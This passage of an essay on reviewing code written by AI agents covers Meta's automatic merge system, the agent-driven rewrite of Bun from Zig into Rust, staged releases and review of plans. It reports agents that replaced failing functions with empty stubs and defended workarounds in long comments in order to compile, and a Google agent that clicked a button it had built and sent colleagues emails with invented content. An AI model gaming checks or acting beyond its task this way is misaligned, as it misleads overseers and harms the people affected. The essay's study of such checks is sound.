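2. A statistical model estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. Only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% from sources with a good record.
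3. A language model reads the change. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that the change is safe, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person.

Changes that pass still wait before they merge, so that someone can object. Many come from what Meta calls runbooks, prepared prompts that each make one kind of edit, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only after 60 days without an incident and with few reverts or rejections, and it has a daily limit on merges. The default for changes written by people is stricter, allowing only the safest 5%. This makes some sense, since a runbook that has made the same edit a thousand times has a track record that an engineer's new idea lacks.

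RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But Meta selected them for being low-risk, so they should have caused fewer incidents whoever reviewed them. To learn what human review would have added, Meta would have to randomly assign some eligible changes to human reviewers. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change by "over 330%", but no duration can fall by more than 100%. Perhaps the figure means that other changes took more than four times as long.

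The results show that a large company can let hundreds of thousands of selected changes through without an obvious disaster, but not that a small shop can do the same. Meta built its risk score from years of incident records, and the shop has only one incident to draw on.

### A million lines that nobody could read

Bun is a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. He explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in handling memory, which Rust's compiler largely prevents. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an Anthropic model that had not yet been released.

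The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 400 lines an hour, reading it once takes about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks. Danjou, in *Bun shipped 1M lines in nine days*, counts 1,009,257 added lines in the pull request for the new code, which would take more than 2,500 hours to read at the same rate. Sumner supervised up to 64 agents at a time and merged the pull request 11 days after the work began.

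Several checks replaced the reading.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner made sure the agents had not deleted or skipped any tests.

**Adversarial review.** For every agent that wrote code, at least two others only looked for reasons the code was wrong. They worked in separate sessions, so they didn't start with the writer's reasoning.

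When Sumner noticed a bad pattern, he changed the agents' instructions and had them redo the work. Some agents, told to make the code compile, had replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Others had written long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner had the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours.

He also read the translation guide himself and tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. The agents wrote the code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Most of the 11 days therefore went into making the code compile, pass the tests and meet the team's standards.

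In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that passing Bun's tests is not enough reason to trust a million unread lines, because Bun's old code had passed the same tests and was still full of bugs. Kelley leads the Zig project, which had fallen out with Bun, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

He is right that the tests can't show that the new code is free of faults. Sumner needed them to show only that the new version behaves like the old one, and a large shared test suite is strong evidence of that. The Rust compiler also catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed, although about 4% of the new code is in blocks where the compiler gives weaker guarantees. Behaviour that no test covers remains a gap, and reviewing agents based on the same model as the agents that wrote the code may not fill it.

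Anthropic says that 19 regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) surfaced after the merge and that the team has fixed them all. This suggests that the gap was real but manageable, though the figure covers only the regressions that someone noticed.

Joel can't use Sumner's method for the payment client. Sumner had an old program whose behaviour defined the right answer, and more than a million checks of that behaviour. The retry change is meant to make the client behave differently, so the old client can't serve as the standard.

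### Releasing in stages

Bun's new version reached users in stages. Anthropic put it into Claude Code in June, before Bun's own users had a regular release. Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding an unreleased Bun version number in his copy of Claude Code. In a staged release, a change goes first to a small group, and the team watches for problems before extending the release or returning to the old version. A fault that every reviewer missed then affects fewer people.

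The group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose the shop sends 5% of its orders through the new payment client on an evening with 2,000 orders, and the client double-charges one order in 1,000. With only 100 orders using the client, the chance of seeing a double charge is about 10%. Hanna would need about 3,000 orders through the client for a 95% chance. If the first evening passed without problems, she would know that the client doesn't fail constantly, but she would learn very little about rare faults.

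Hanna should also compare the provider's list of charges with the shop's orders. A chart of failed orders would have shown no problem with the agent's first version, because the client recorded one successful payment while the provider took the money twice. Before the release, she should decide how many mismatches will make her stop.

Rolling back to the previous version can itself cause problems. The new client stores a payment key with each order. If the old client can't read orders in that form, rolling back will break the checkout. The shop can avoid this by releasing the database change first, checking that the old client still works with it, and then releasing the new client.

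Even a perfect rollback of the code doesn't undo every effect of an edit. It doesn't return a customer's money, restore deleted records without a backup, or make a leaked password secret again. Boonstra reports that a Google agent with automatic approval was asked to create a button and then clicked it, which sent fifty colleagues emails with invented content. Restoring an earlier version of the code could not recall those emails, and Nadia can't take back advice that support staff have already given from a wrong page.

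For such changes, a team can delay the effect. The shop could hold automatic emails for ten minutes, or mark records as deleted a month before erasing them. It could also run the new code alongside the old code and only log what the new code would have done. Where none of this is possible, checks before the merge are the only protection, which is why the payment change scored 2 for reversal.

### Reviewing plans, prompts or evidence instead of diffs

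Some developers think people should stop reading diffs. Of the 50 documents that Treude and Baltes reviewed, six proposed reviewing the instructions given to the agent, four of them as a replacement for reviewing the code. Others proposed moving review into the conversation in which the agent does the work.

Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a review product called Delta. A reviewer opens a side conversation with its own working copy of the code, asks the agent to explain or revise something, and leaves comments that stay attached to the code as it changes. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself in this way. Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor, partly because outside contributors are used to them.

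A wrong approach is easier to see in a two-sentence plan than in a 2,000-line edit, and the reviewer can correct it before the agent writes anything. If Joel had wanted the client to ask the provider about the original request, he could have said so at the planning stage. But early design review may matter less now for another reason. Clinton notes that agents can build several working versions of a feature within hours, so a team no longer loses months by choosing badly at the start.

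A good plan doesn't guarantee good code. "Retry up to five times, and send a key so that the provider charges only once" is a sound plan that Joel would have approved, but the agent then created the key inside the loop. The same instructions can also produce a correct program one day and a faulty one the next, so reviewers can't tell what the code will do by approving the prompt alone.

Reviewing evidence means judging tests and trial runs without reading the code itself, which is roughly how Sumner accepted Bun. This works if the evidence doesn't rest on the same assumptions as the code. The agent's own payment test did, so a reviewer who saw only a list of passed tests would have approved code that charged twice.

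Conversations also make poor records for an auditor. A change that someone reviewed carefully in Delta may have no pull request comments, so it would look unreviewed in most statistics researchers use. Treude and Baltes found no measurement of whether any proposed alternative improves review.

More cautious proposals keep diff review and add to it. Propel, which sells review tools, wants each change to state the agent's goal, limits and permissions, and the evidence to expect. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems prepare the description, suggest reviewers and look for faults, while people decide at each stage. Nobody has yet tested this design as a whole. For the payment client, Joel would do well to agree the plan with Hanna first, ask for a test with a late response, and still read the diff, because the fault was one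 line in the wrong place.
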